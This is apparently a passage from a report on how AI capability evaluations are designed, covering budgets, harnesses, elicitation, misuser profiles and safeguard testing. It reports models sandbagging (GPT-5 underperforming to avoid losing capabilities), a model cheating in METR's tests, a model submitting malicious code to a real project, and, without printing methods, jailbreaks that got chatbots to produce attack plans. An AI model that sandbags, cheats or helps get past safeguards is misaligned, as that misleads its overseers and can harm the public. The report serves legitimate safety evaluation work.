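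UK AISI sometimes uses a small budget on purpose. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks progress over time, capped each task at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness. The institute acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. Without the cap, those models would succeed so often that it could not calculate a time horizon for them. GPT-5.5, for example, always solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt without it. The capped figures are suitable for measuring a trend, but not for showing that a model could not carry out a given attack.

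A test with too few attempts can also miss an ability. GPT-5.4 never finished the 32-step attack in ten attempts, but a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported one success in ten attempts, and the institute later reported three in ten. The testers may have changed the model version or the settings, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

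### Keeping track of a long session

A model can use a large budget only if it keeps track of what it has done. A session of 50 million tokens is far too long to fit in its context window, which is the text it can read at once. A harness that drops the oldest text will lose a password that the model found early in an attack and needs hours later. Compaction, which helped GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's long cyber exercises, avoids this by replacing older parts of the session with a shorter record of what still matters.

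OpenAI concluded that a harness without compaction would understate what some models can do. The UK institute also used compaction in its budget study, but could not determine how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the models. Newer models did, however, gain more than older ones in the same type of harness.

An evaluator who increases the budget but leaves out compaction may see scores level off and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

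### Does the pattern hold outside hacking?

The evidence outside hacking is weaker and more mixed. A larger budget barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's test of Claude Code. The UK institute cites METR's results as a sign that its own findings may not hold for all software work.

Even within security, a gap measured on one kind of task is a poor estimate of the gap on another. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares attack and defence in one harness. On hacking challenges, success rose steadily as the testers allowed more spending per attempt. On investigations of security logs, the strongest models came close to their best performance within about 20 tool calls. Investigators depend more on choosing good searches than on long reasoning, which may explain why extra spending soon stopped helping.

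### What later users could add

The third step of the argument requires some later user to do better than the evaluator. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with little money and no help from experts or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. A basic agent using this model solved 58% of them on a single try.

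The researchers then tried five ways to improve the agent: more tries, more steps per try, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, further training on its own successful attempts, and harness changes that the model designed. Eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, cost less than $36 and could improve the agent's success rate by more than 40%, which implies a rate above 81%. Rewriting the prompts worked best.

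Part of this gain comes from extra tries, because the comparison is between one try and several. An attacker can retry freely when cracking a file on a private computer, but not when attacking a login page that locks the account after a few failures. In the second case, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which usually takes more computing. It doesn't necessarily take much data. Training on 33 successful attempts improved the model's results on puzzles it had not trained on.

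Better harnesses are also easy to find. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which one model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. An evaluator who used one of the weakest harnesses would miss abilities that anyone could get from the model by downloading a better one.

The strongest objection to the third step is that building an effective harness takes expertise. Riegler and colleagues spent months building theirs. They accept that the need for expertise stops the typical attacker, but not the state-backed groups and organised criminals that most concern governments, and they point out that a harness becomes easy to obtain once someone publishes it. The third step is therefore most plausible for skilled attackers and for models that remain available while public tools improve.

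### When a score is too high

The first step, that a model can do at least as much as its score shows, also has exceptions. A model may know the answers from its training data, or cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The harness may also do the work instead of the model.

Riegler and colleagues built a harness around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) and tested it on a program with nine planted flaws. The harness included pattern-matching rules, handwritten test inputs and a crash detector, and the full system found all nine flaws. Without the rules and handwritten inputs, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, though it pointed to two of the nine faulty lines. In the full system, another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model.

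An evaluator who credited the model with all nine would be badly wrong. But the figure may still be relevant to a claim about misuse, because an attacker could use the harness too. It doesn't show that withholding the model would make the attacker less dangerous. An evaluator can check whether it would by running the harness with a weaker model, or with no model, and reporting the difference.

### How evaluators draw out a model's abilities

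An evaluator cannot try everything that later users might try. METR's elicitation guidelines therefore recommend doing some basic work and then judging which remaining failures someone else could easily fix. The evaluator first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a good harness. The evaluator then runs it on a set of development tasks, reads the failed attempts and sorts the failures into three types.

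| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, but counts any that remain in the final test as failures |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious, or works on it during development and accepts what remains |

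A small change would fix a spurious failure on almost any task, so a later user would probably fix it too. A failure that comes from a trade-off is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may worsen performance on others. For example, telling the model to check its work less would save tokens on a long task but could lead to more mistakes on a tricky one.

The guidelines also include a stopping rule. The evaluator can stop after fixing all spurious failures and meeting one of two further conditions: they have dealt with every other major type of failure, or they have fixed the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. After the final test, the evaluator explains every run that fell short of full marks and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to beat that result. METR described these rules as informed guesses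 and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

METR allows an evaluator to count a spurious failure as a success. This makes sense for a crash just before a correct answer, but is doubtful for a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 32% overall and 80% on the questions it answered. Counting every refusal as a success would raise the overall score to 92%. These figures don't show what the model would have scored without refusals, because the refused questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

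Refusals can make a test understate what a model knows. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests but scored highly on those they answered. Testing a version of the model that refuses less is a better way to measure its ability than any correction to the score. OpenAI gave the UK institute and CAISI such versions of GPT-5.5.

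UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the institute's own checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They then look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that might help. They also report methods that did not help, which is useful to outside readers because a result that ten serious attempts failed to improve is much stronger evidence than one that nobody tried to improve. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

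### Separating the tasks

The more an evaluator adjusts a setup to a set of tasks, the less the score on those tasks predicts performance on others. The harness that found all nine planted flaws had gone through five versions, each tested on the same nine flaws. An early version scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the program.

To prevent this, an evaluator can divide the tasks into exploratory, tuning and held-out groups. The evaluator reads every transcript from the exploratory tasks and works out fixes, then compares the finished setups on the tuning tasks and chooses the best. The evaluator runs that setup once on the held-out tasks, which nobody has used until then, and reports that score.

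The first two groups are separate because a fix invented for one task will usually look better on that task than on others. The held-out group is necessary because the best result in any comparison is partly due to luck, for example when a developer tries ten harnesses and reports the highest score.

METR's guidelines split tasks into only two groups, development and test, so evaluators use the same tasks to invent fixes and to choose between setups. Two groups may be more practical when tasks are scarce. The UK institute has only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so a three-way split would leave about two in each group. With either split, a much higher score on the development tasks than on the final test suggests that the setup has become too closely fitted to the development tasks.

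### Models that withhold ability

A model might also score low because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools and a larger budget may not help in that case. To find methods that do, researchers train models to hide a skill they are known to have, then test whether any can bring it back.

*The Elicitation Game* describes experiments with models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Some were trained with an existing method, and others with a new one designed to make the skill harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the skill in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning (further training) recovered the skill from the more resistant models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, but an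 evaluator with ordinary API access may not be able to do it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present. A second team had to find those two. After 160 hours without training the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

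But training on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The team still struggled to identify them because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

This confusion is a serious problem for someone testing whether a model is deceptive. It matters much less to an evaluator measuring what the model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one whatever caused the increase. If an honest model improves after seeing one example, the earlier test understated its ability too.

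The method failed when the examples came from different tasks, so an evaluator needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, and may not have one if the task is beyond human experts. These models had learned a simple rule about a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own may be harder to unlock.

### GPT-5.5 and signs of test awareness

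Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, after reading that high scores might get the skill removed or prevent the model's release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% on a task where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model to show no sandbagging in any of Apollo's tests for it. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities.

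However, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% of the samples without it. In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception test. The incentive seems to have helped it recognise the test, so it may have performed well partly because it realised that Apollo was checking for sandbagging.

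The high score did not depend on these visible signs. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs, the model answered more than 99% of those correctly. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned such suspicions less often. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of being tested or that its awareness might be less visible.

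Apollo's result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not hide its ability in this test. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it believed that a high score would have real negative consequences for it.

### Limits on people and limits on the model

An evaluator may use elicitation to put an upper limit on what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools for it or training it further. An evaluator may also use it to put an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in real use brings out an ability or behaviour that never appeared in testing.

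Evaluators can estimate an upper limit on what misusers could do with a model by attempting the misuse themselves. They can defend this limit by comparing their skill, time and money with those of the misusers they have in mind. If a large professional team could not get a model to carry out an attack, a lone amateur with the same published methods probably couldn't either. The comparison is much less convincing for an open-weight model, because no team can match everyone who will work on it over the following years. With a hosted model, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and add restrictions if the result changes.

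That comparison does little to set a limit on the model's own behaviour, since the danger does not come from a skilled user. The evaluator has to argue that whatever held the model back in the test would also have appeared during training on similar tasks, and that the training would have removed it. This argument is weakest if the model holds back only on a few important tasks that the training leaves out. Training on examples written by people may also fail to bring out the model's best work, because its most effective strategies may be ones no person would use.

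To support its judgment that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had the model attack widely used, well-protected software for several days with large amounts of computing. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack, mainly because it was poor at choosing which leads to pursue. This was a serious attempt to find the most people could get from the model, and the failure looks real rather than spurious, in METR's terms. Apollo tested whether the model was holding back. Neither test can replace the other, because results can understate what a model can do if it is either under-equipped or holding back.

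### Can a critic always claim there is a gap?

A developer might object that the elicitation-gap argument has no end, because a critic can always claim that a better prompt or harness exists and no test can prove otherwise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) partly supports this objection, stating that the limits of evaluations create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is also unclear whether tests of biological and chemical capabilities underestimate or overestimate the risk.

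An unsupported claim that a test understates what a model can do is not evidence of danger. But evaluators can make such claims testable by publishing a budget curve, which plots success against the amount spent, and by fixing a stopping rule before they start. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. OpenAI advises evaluators to present the result as a lower bound if the score is still rising when the money runs out.

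An evaluator could agree in advance to stop increasing the budget if none of 60 independent runs succeeds during the last doubling. With 95% confidence, that doubling adds less than five percentage points to the success rate. Repeated runs on the same few tasks are not fully independent, so the evaluator would need a good variety of tasks.

Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The table gives a hypothetical example.

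| Token limit per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1.00 | 4% | $25 |
| 10 million | $1.90 | 10% | $19 |
| 20 million | $3.60 | 22% | $16 |
| 40 million | $6.60 | 30% | $22 |
| 80 million | $12.00 | 33% | $36 |

The cost per success is lowest at 20 million tokens. Beyond that point, much of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The UK institute suggests using this low point to choose a budget, which is sensible for estimating what an attack costs. But an evaluator who wants to know the most the model can do needs a larger budget, because the success rate in this example rises from 22% to 33% beyond that point.

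Governments and leading developers can easily afford to test models with large token budgets. At the institute's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Running 100 tasks ten times each at the average cost would come to about $10,000, which is a lot for a small academic team.

If a model's score stops rising with more attempts, that shows only that more attempts would not help in that particular harness. In the corrected Naptime tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with the original prompt after both 10 and 20 attempts, but the tools raised its score to 0.55. Evaluators therefore also need a rule for when to stop trying new methods. They could use METR's rule about the most important causes of failure, then give a second team a fixed number of hours to try to beat the result on held-out tasks. With enough access, they could also fine-tune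 the model on a few correct examples to check for hidden ability.

If an evaluator has done all this, a critic who still claims a large gap should name a method or resource the evaluator left out and explain why it would matter. A developer that calls its model incapable should be equally specific about what it tried, because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it applies only to one test configuration.

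## Which misuser should a test imitate, and should safeguards be on?

An evaluator who wants realistic misuse settings must decide which misuser to imitate. An amateur with a free chatbot account and a state-backed team with its own computers are both realistic, and a model may greatly help the amateur without helping the team at all. OpenAI advises evaluators to match a safeguard test to the adversary, which requires describing that adversary before the test starts.

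### Describing the misuser

A useful description covers the misuser's skill, money, time, access to models and reaction to a ban. The table gives three hypothetical examples.

| | Amateur | Skilled developer | Professional team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill in the subject | Only what the model explains | Some | Expert |
| Skill with language models | Copies published methods | Builds a harness | Retrains the model |
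| Money | $100 | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Time | One weekend | Two months | One year |
| Access | Consumer apps | APIs | Model weights |
| After a ban | Gives up | Opens up to ten new accounts | Carries on, because it runs the model itself |

With a description like this, an evaluator can make a claim that other people can check, such as "a skilled developer with $5,000 and two months has less than a 5% chance of getting a working exploit for this server", rather than the uncheckable claim that a model is "safe against realistic misuse".

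*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses a similar scale. It distinguishes ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams that can modify the whole system, and well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing rival a developer's.

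The misuser's own skill in the subject matters less as models improve. According to UK AISI, models began in 2025 to complete cyber tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. Irregular, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, judged that the model gives significant help to novice and moderately skilled attackers and some help even to highly skilled ones. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026, reportedly breaking into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. A test that imitates an amateur should therefore let the tester ask the model for help with every technical problem, and perhaps ask more than one model.

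Access also includes which models a misuser can use. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology prompts. The share that they correctly refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, so the share varied widely even among Anthropic's models. A misuser with an ordinary Anthropic account could try whichever available model refuses least, as long as it is good enough for the job. Some misusers, however, cannot get access to restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5.2. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers.

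The most important misuser depends on the danger. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. For cyberattacks, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). On this view, a biology test should imitate a novice and a cyber test a professional team.

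An evaluator can compare groups of misusers by estimating how many extra successful attacks the model would cause. Suppose 10,000 amateurs would each have a 0.1% chance of success with the model and none without it, while 20 professional teams would each have a 20% chance with it and 15% without it. The model adds ten expected successes by amateurs and one by the teams. The amateurs are the bigger concern unless a team's attack does more than ten times as much damage as an amateur's. Nobody knows the real numbers well, but writing down even rough estimates makes clear why the evaluator chose a particular misuser.

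### The price of trying again

A low success rate gives little protection against someone who can retry cheaply. If each independent attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, a misuser has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in *k* = 100 attempts, by the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. If each attempt costs *c* = $2, the expected cost per success is c / p, or $200. A misuser who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs to budget for 299 attempts, which cost about $600.

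The cost per success can fall quickly. In Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, the average success rate rose from 9% with GPT-5.4 to 26% with GPT-5.5. The average cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7, close to what the higher success rate alone would produce.

Bans change this arithmetic. Let *b* be the chance that a failed attempt gets the misuser's account banned. Someone who keeps trying until the first success or the first ban succeeds with probability

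P = p / (p + b(1 − p))

With *p* = 1% and *b* = 5%, the chance of success is about 17%, and with *b* = 20% it is about 5%. But a misuser who can buy a new account for an amount *a* never has to stop. The expected cost per success, leaving out the first account, becomes

c / p + a × b(1 − p) / p

If a new account costs $50 and *b* is 5%, a misuser is banned five times on average per success and spends about $450 instead of $200. That ban rate stops most misusers who would give up after one ban, but only raises the cost for those who would open another account. An evaluator can't measure *b* if the developer has exempted the test account from bans.

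The formulas also hold only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but in practice attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 its expert-level cyber tasks, the model succeeded on 66.7% of single attempts. If each attempt on each task had that chance, five attempts would solve 99.6% of the tasks, but according to OpenAI they solved 90.5%. For GPT-5.4, the single-attempt rate of 52.4% implies 97.6% with five attempts, and the actual figure was 71.4%. This is probably because each model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *BioTIER* found a similar pattern in refusals. Most of the prompts that its four best models wrongly answered were about a single theme, so a misuser with a different aim would gain much less by asking again.

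The effect of this correlation depends on whether the misuser needs to break into a particular target. Suppose the model's attacks succeed half the time on one server in 50 and never on the other 49. The average success rate is 1%, as before. A misuser who makes 100 attempts on one particular server has only a 2% chance of success, because the model probably can't exploit that server at all. A misuser who makes one attempt on each of 100 different servers still has a 63% chance of breaking into at least one. The simple formula is therefore much more accurate for a criminal looking for any victim than for a spy with a single target.

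Repeated attempts can also be risky for the attacker, depending on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cyber-trained version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They note that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when using a private machine to search open-source code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden.

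### Safeguards off, safeguards on, or the whole product

After choosing a misuser to imitate, the evaluator decides how to handle safeguards. Three designs are common, and a low success rate means something different in each.

| Design | What the tester does | What a low success rate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Runs a version that rarely refuses, without filters and with a strong harness | The model lacks the ability | How well the safeguards work |
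| Safeguards on and attacked | Tries to get prohibited answers past the live safeguards | The safeguards stop this kind of attacker | Whether the answers would have been any use |
| End-to-end attempt | Starts with a harmful goal and uses the product as the misuser would | This misuser is unlikely to reach the goal with this product | Whether weak ability or strong safeguards made the difference |

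Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, as in SecureBio's tests, and can also distort a ranking. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents' biology skills, includes a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused any of the benchmark's tasks. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers could conclude that the older model was better at this task than the newer Claude models.

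CAISI's experts worked with the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to their reduced-refusal version whenever the launch version refused. This is an efficient way to test the model's knowledge, but it can't show what a misuser would get, because a misuser doesn't have the reduced-refusal version.

Tests with safeguards off need a well-sealed environment. In 2026, several cyber tests led to intrusions into real systems, including four that Anthropic disclosed. In a UK AISI test with cyber safeguards off and internet access on, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute has since changed its security.

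An end-to-end attempt comes closest to showing what people want to know, but testers can rarely finish one because they can't carry out a real attack. Instead, they stop at a plan that experts judge, or attack a simulated target, which may be easier than a real one. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, but the network had no defensive tools. The institute concluded only that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

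Low capability and strong safeguards are separate grounds for reassurance, since either can prevent harm without the other. If a misuser gets past the safeguards with probability *s*, and the model then completes the attack with probability *q*, the overall chance of success is *s* × *q*. Two very different models can have the same product:

| | Gets past safeguards (s) | Completes the attack (q) | Overall | Overall after someone publishes a working bypass | Overall after a new harness makes q five times higher |
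|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Model B | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |

An end-to-end test would give both models the same score, but they could become unsafe in different ways. Model A would become unsafe if its safeguards failed, which could happen in a day, and model B would if someone found a better way to use it. The developer of A should therefore keep paying people to attack the safeguards, while the developer of B should repeat the capability test as harnesses improve and budgets grow.

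OpenAI has relied on both limits in its models' abilities and safeguards. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the models can find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help. It also describes safeguards that it adapted to each model's abilities. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so it can no longer point to a lack of ability, and the case for releasing Astra depends much more on evidence that the safeguards work.

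### UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards

UK AISI had experts attack GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch. OpenAI reports that they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different requests. It took six hours of expert work to develop and got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions.

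OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final configuration worked, because the version OpenAI gave it was misconfigured. OpenAI says that the configuration it launched blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other campaigns with outside experts. This is some evidence of improvement, but a failed attempt to find a new jailbreak would be stronger evidence, since a developer can adjust its safeguards to stop attacks it has already seen. The institute's test shows that experts could break an earlier version in less than a working day, but not whether they could have broken the version that customers received.

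GPT-5.5 looked much better in OpenAI's own refusal tests, where it followed the company's cyber policy in 92.8% of difficult cases drawn from real use and 97.5% of synthetic ones. These figures are compatible with the institute's result because OpenAI tested the model on a fixed set of difficult requests, while the institute tested it against specialists who kept looking for a weakness until they found one.

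Most of the cost of a universal jailbreak comes before its first success. Suppose an expert spends six hours finding one, at $200 an hour, for a total of $1,200. That comes to $60 per request if the developer notices the method and blocks it after 20 requests, but only $1.20 if it lasts for 1,000. Anyone who learns the method from the expert pays nothing. The six hours therefore measure the difficulty for the first attacker only. To estimate the danger from later ones, an evaluator would also need to know how long a jailbreak keeps working after people start to use it.

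A test may miss some of a product's layers of protection. OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out cyber content and a slower one that decides whether to block it, and it can review, restrict or ban accounts whose activity looks dangerous. In its biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got past the model's own refusals, but a separate classifier identified the jailbreaks that mattered. A test without that classifier would have recorded failures that the product would have stopped. A six-hour test on a single account may also end before an account review would have begun.

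### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO staff made an end-to-end attempt using products that are open to anyone. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026), released to the public on November 18, gives the results. The staff picked the four most popular AI platforms based on usage statistics: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D in the results.

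All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The plans named specific targets and methods, and three of the four suggested a time. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but GAO got around them each time with common techniques.

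These tests avoid developers' most common objection, that the evaluator used an API or a system prompt that ordinary users never see. The companies do not seem to have contested the method. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) quotes GAO's summary of their response, in which company officials generally said they "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms". The summary has no separate statement from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

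GAO's result is strong evidence against any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a determined person, because one failure is enough to refute such a claim and GAO found one on each platform it tried. The result is much weaker evidence about how often misusers would succeed. One plan per platform doesn't give a success rate, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests also can't be used to rank the companies, even by someone who knows which letter stands for which platform, because GAO tested the platforms with different scenarios.

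It is harder to judge how much the chatbots added. According to GAO, the information in the plans wasn't new, but the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Repeating public information could still add danger, because a plan that takes an afternoon may attract people who would never have spent months on research. To measure how much the chatbots helped, an evaluator would have to give the same task to similar people who had only a search engine, and compare the time they took and the quality of their plans. Even with a plan, a misuser would still need materials, practical skill and luck to carry out an attack, and GAO didn't test whether a chatbot helps with those.

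GAO lists account suspension among the safeguards it encountered. A misuser who gave up when a company suspended their account would have done worse on that company's platform than one who kept trying, so a future test could report results for both.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban anyone who downloads it, and users can remove its refusals and run it without filters. A test of the model as released is therefore relevant mainly to users who don't modify it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, tested four current open-weight models on 194 direct requests for malicious work as agents. Full refusal rates ranged from 58.2% (K2-Horizon) to 71.6% (GLM-5.2).

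The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, though highly motivated ones are a concern. But as Tse and colleagues explain, a professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once, and can then publish the modified model for amateurs to download. An evaluator testing what amateurs could do with an open-weight model should therefore assume that they may have a version that doesn't refuse, even though they still lack the team's other skills. Very large models are a partial exception, because few amateurs can afford the hardware to run them.

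The most detailed published test of this kind is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which it carried out before releasing the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues defined the misuser as a group with technical expertise, good software for further training, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. The group could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then imitated this group, using OpenAI's own training methods.

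The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored 0 on one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. The retrained model scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. On SecureBio's separate tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five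 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The cyber training achieved little. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every exercise on a simulated network. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Extra methods, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four points each.

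OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released gpt-oss. The study deserves more trust than a simple count of refusals, since the attackers had resources that few real misusers could match. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of its weaknesses. Their harness was basic, their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and they did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, and the result applies only to the methods of 2025.

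The study also retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, so it compared the worst case for OpenAI's own model with the ordinary case for its rivals. This would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to existing dangers, which strengthens the conclusion that the release added little. However, a series of releases that each add a little danger could eventually add a lot.

More recent guidance treats this kind of test as standard. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with malicious retraining a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also recommend testing other changes that users can make, such as editing the model's internal values, merging it with another model or compressing it. They recommend a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no safeguards outside the model will limit what a misuser can do with it. *The 2026 Singapore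 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that evaluators need to retrain open-weight models maliciously to assess the worst case, but it notes that how to estimate that case rigorously remains unclear.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may protect an open-weight model better than refusals do, because a user can't elicit knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted malicious retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards. In OpenAI's study, however, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable closed model, although it had trained on about half as much biology data. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information through a search tool. To test whether filtering works, an evaluator should therefore retrain the model and give it relevant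 documents, as a misuser would.

The timing of the test matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened access through the API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

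### Can a test be too strong?

A developer may object that expert testers with large budgets make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. The objection is reasonable. If ten specialists break a filter after a month of work with unlimited accounts, a headline that the filter "fails" will mislead people who mainly worry about teenagers or lone amateurs. A test can also exaggerate the danger if it leaves out obstacles a real misuser would face, such as bans or an alert defender.

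But very strong tests are useful to developers when the results are reassuring, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, because a weaker misuser would probably have failed too. If a strong team succeeds, the evaluator learns that the attack is possible but not whether the stated misuser could carry it out.

The best response to such a success is to repeat the test with fewer resources. Suppose an evaluator tries an attack 20 times at each of four budgets and gets these results.

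| Budget per attempt | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 17 |

With all four rows, readers can find the result for the misuser they care about. The bottom row alone would alarm people who worry about amateurs, and the top row alone would reassure people who should worry about organised crime. Readers can also see how uncertain the reassuring result is, because 0 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The evaluator should reduce skill and access in the same way, for example by giving the attack to people who know only what experts have already published.

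The objection is weakest against a capability test with safeguards off. Such a test measures what the model can do under strong conditions, so a large budget doesn't exaggerate the result as long as the evaluator reports the budget and makes no claim about ordinary misusers. The objection is strongest when evaluators run a safeguard test and never say which misuser they were imitating.

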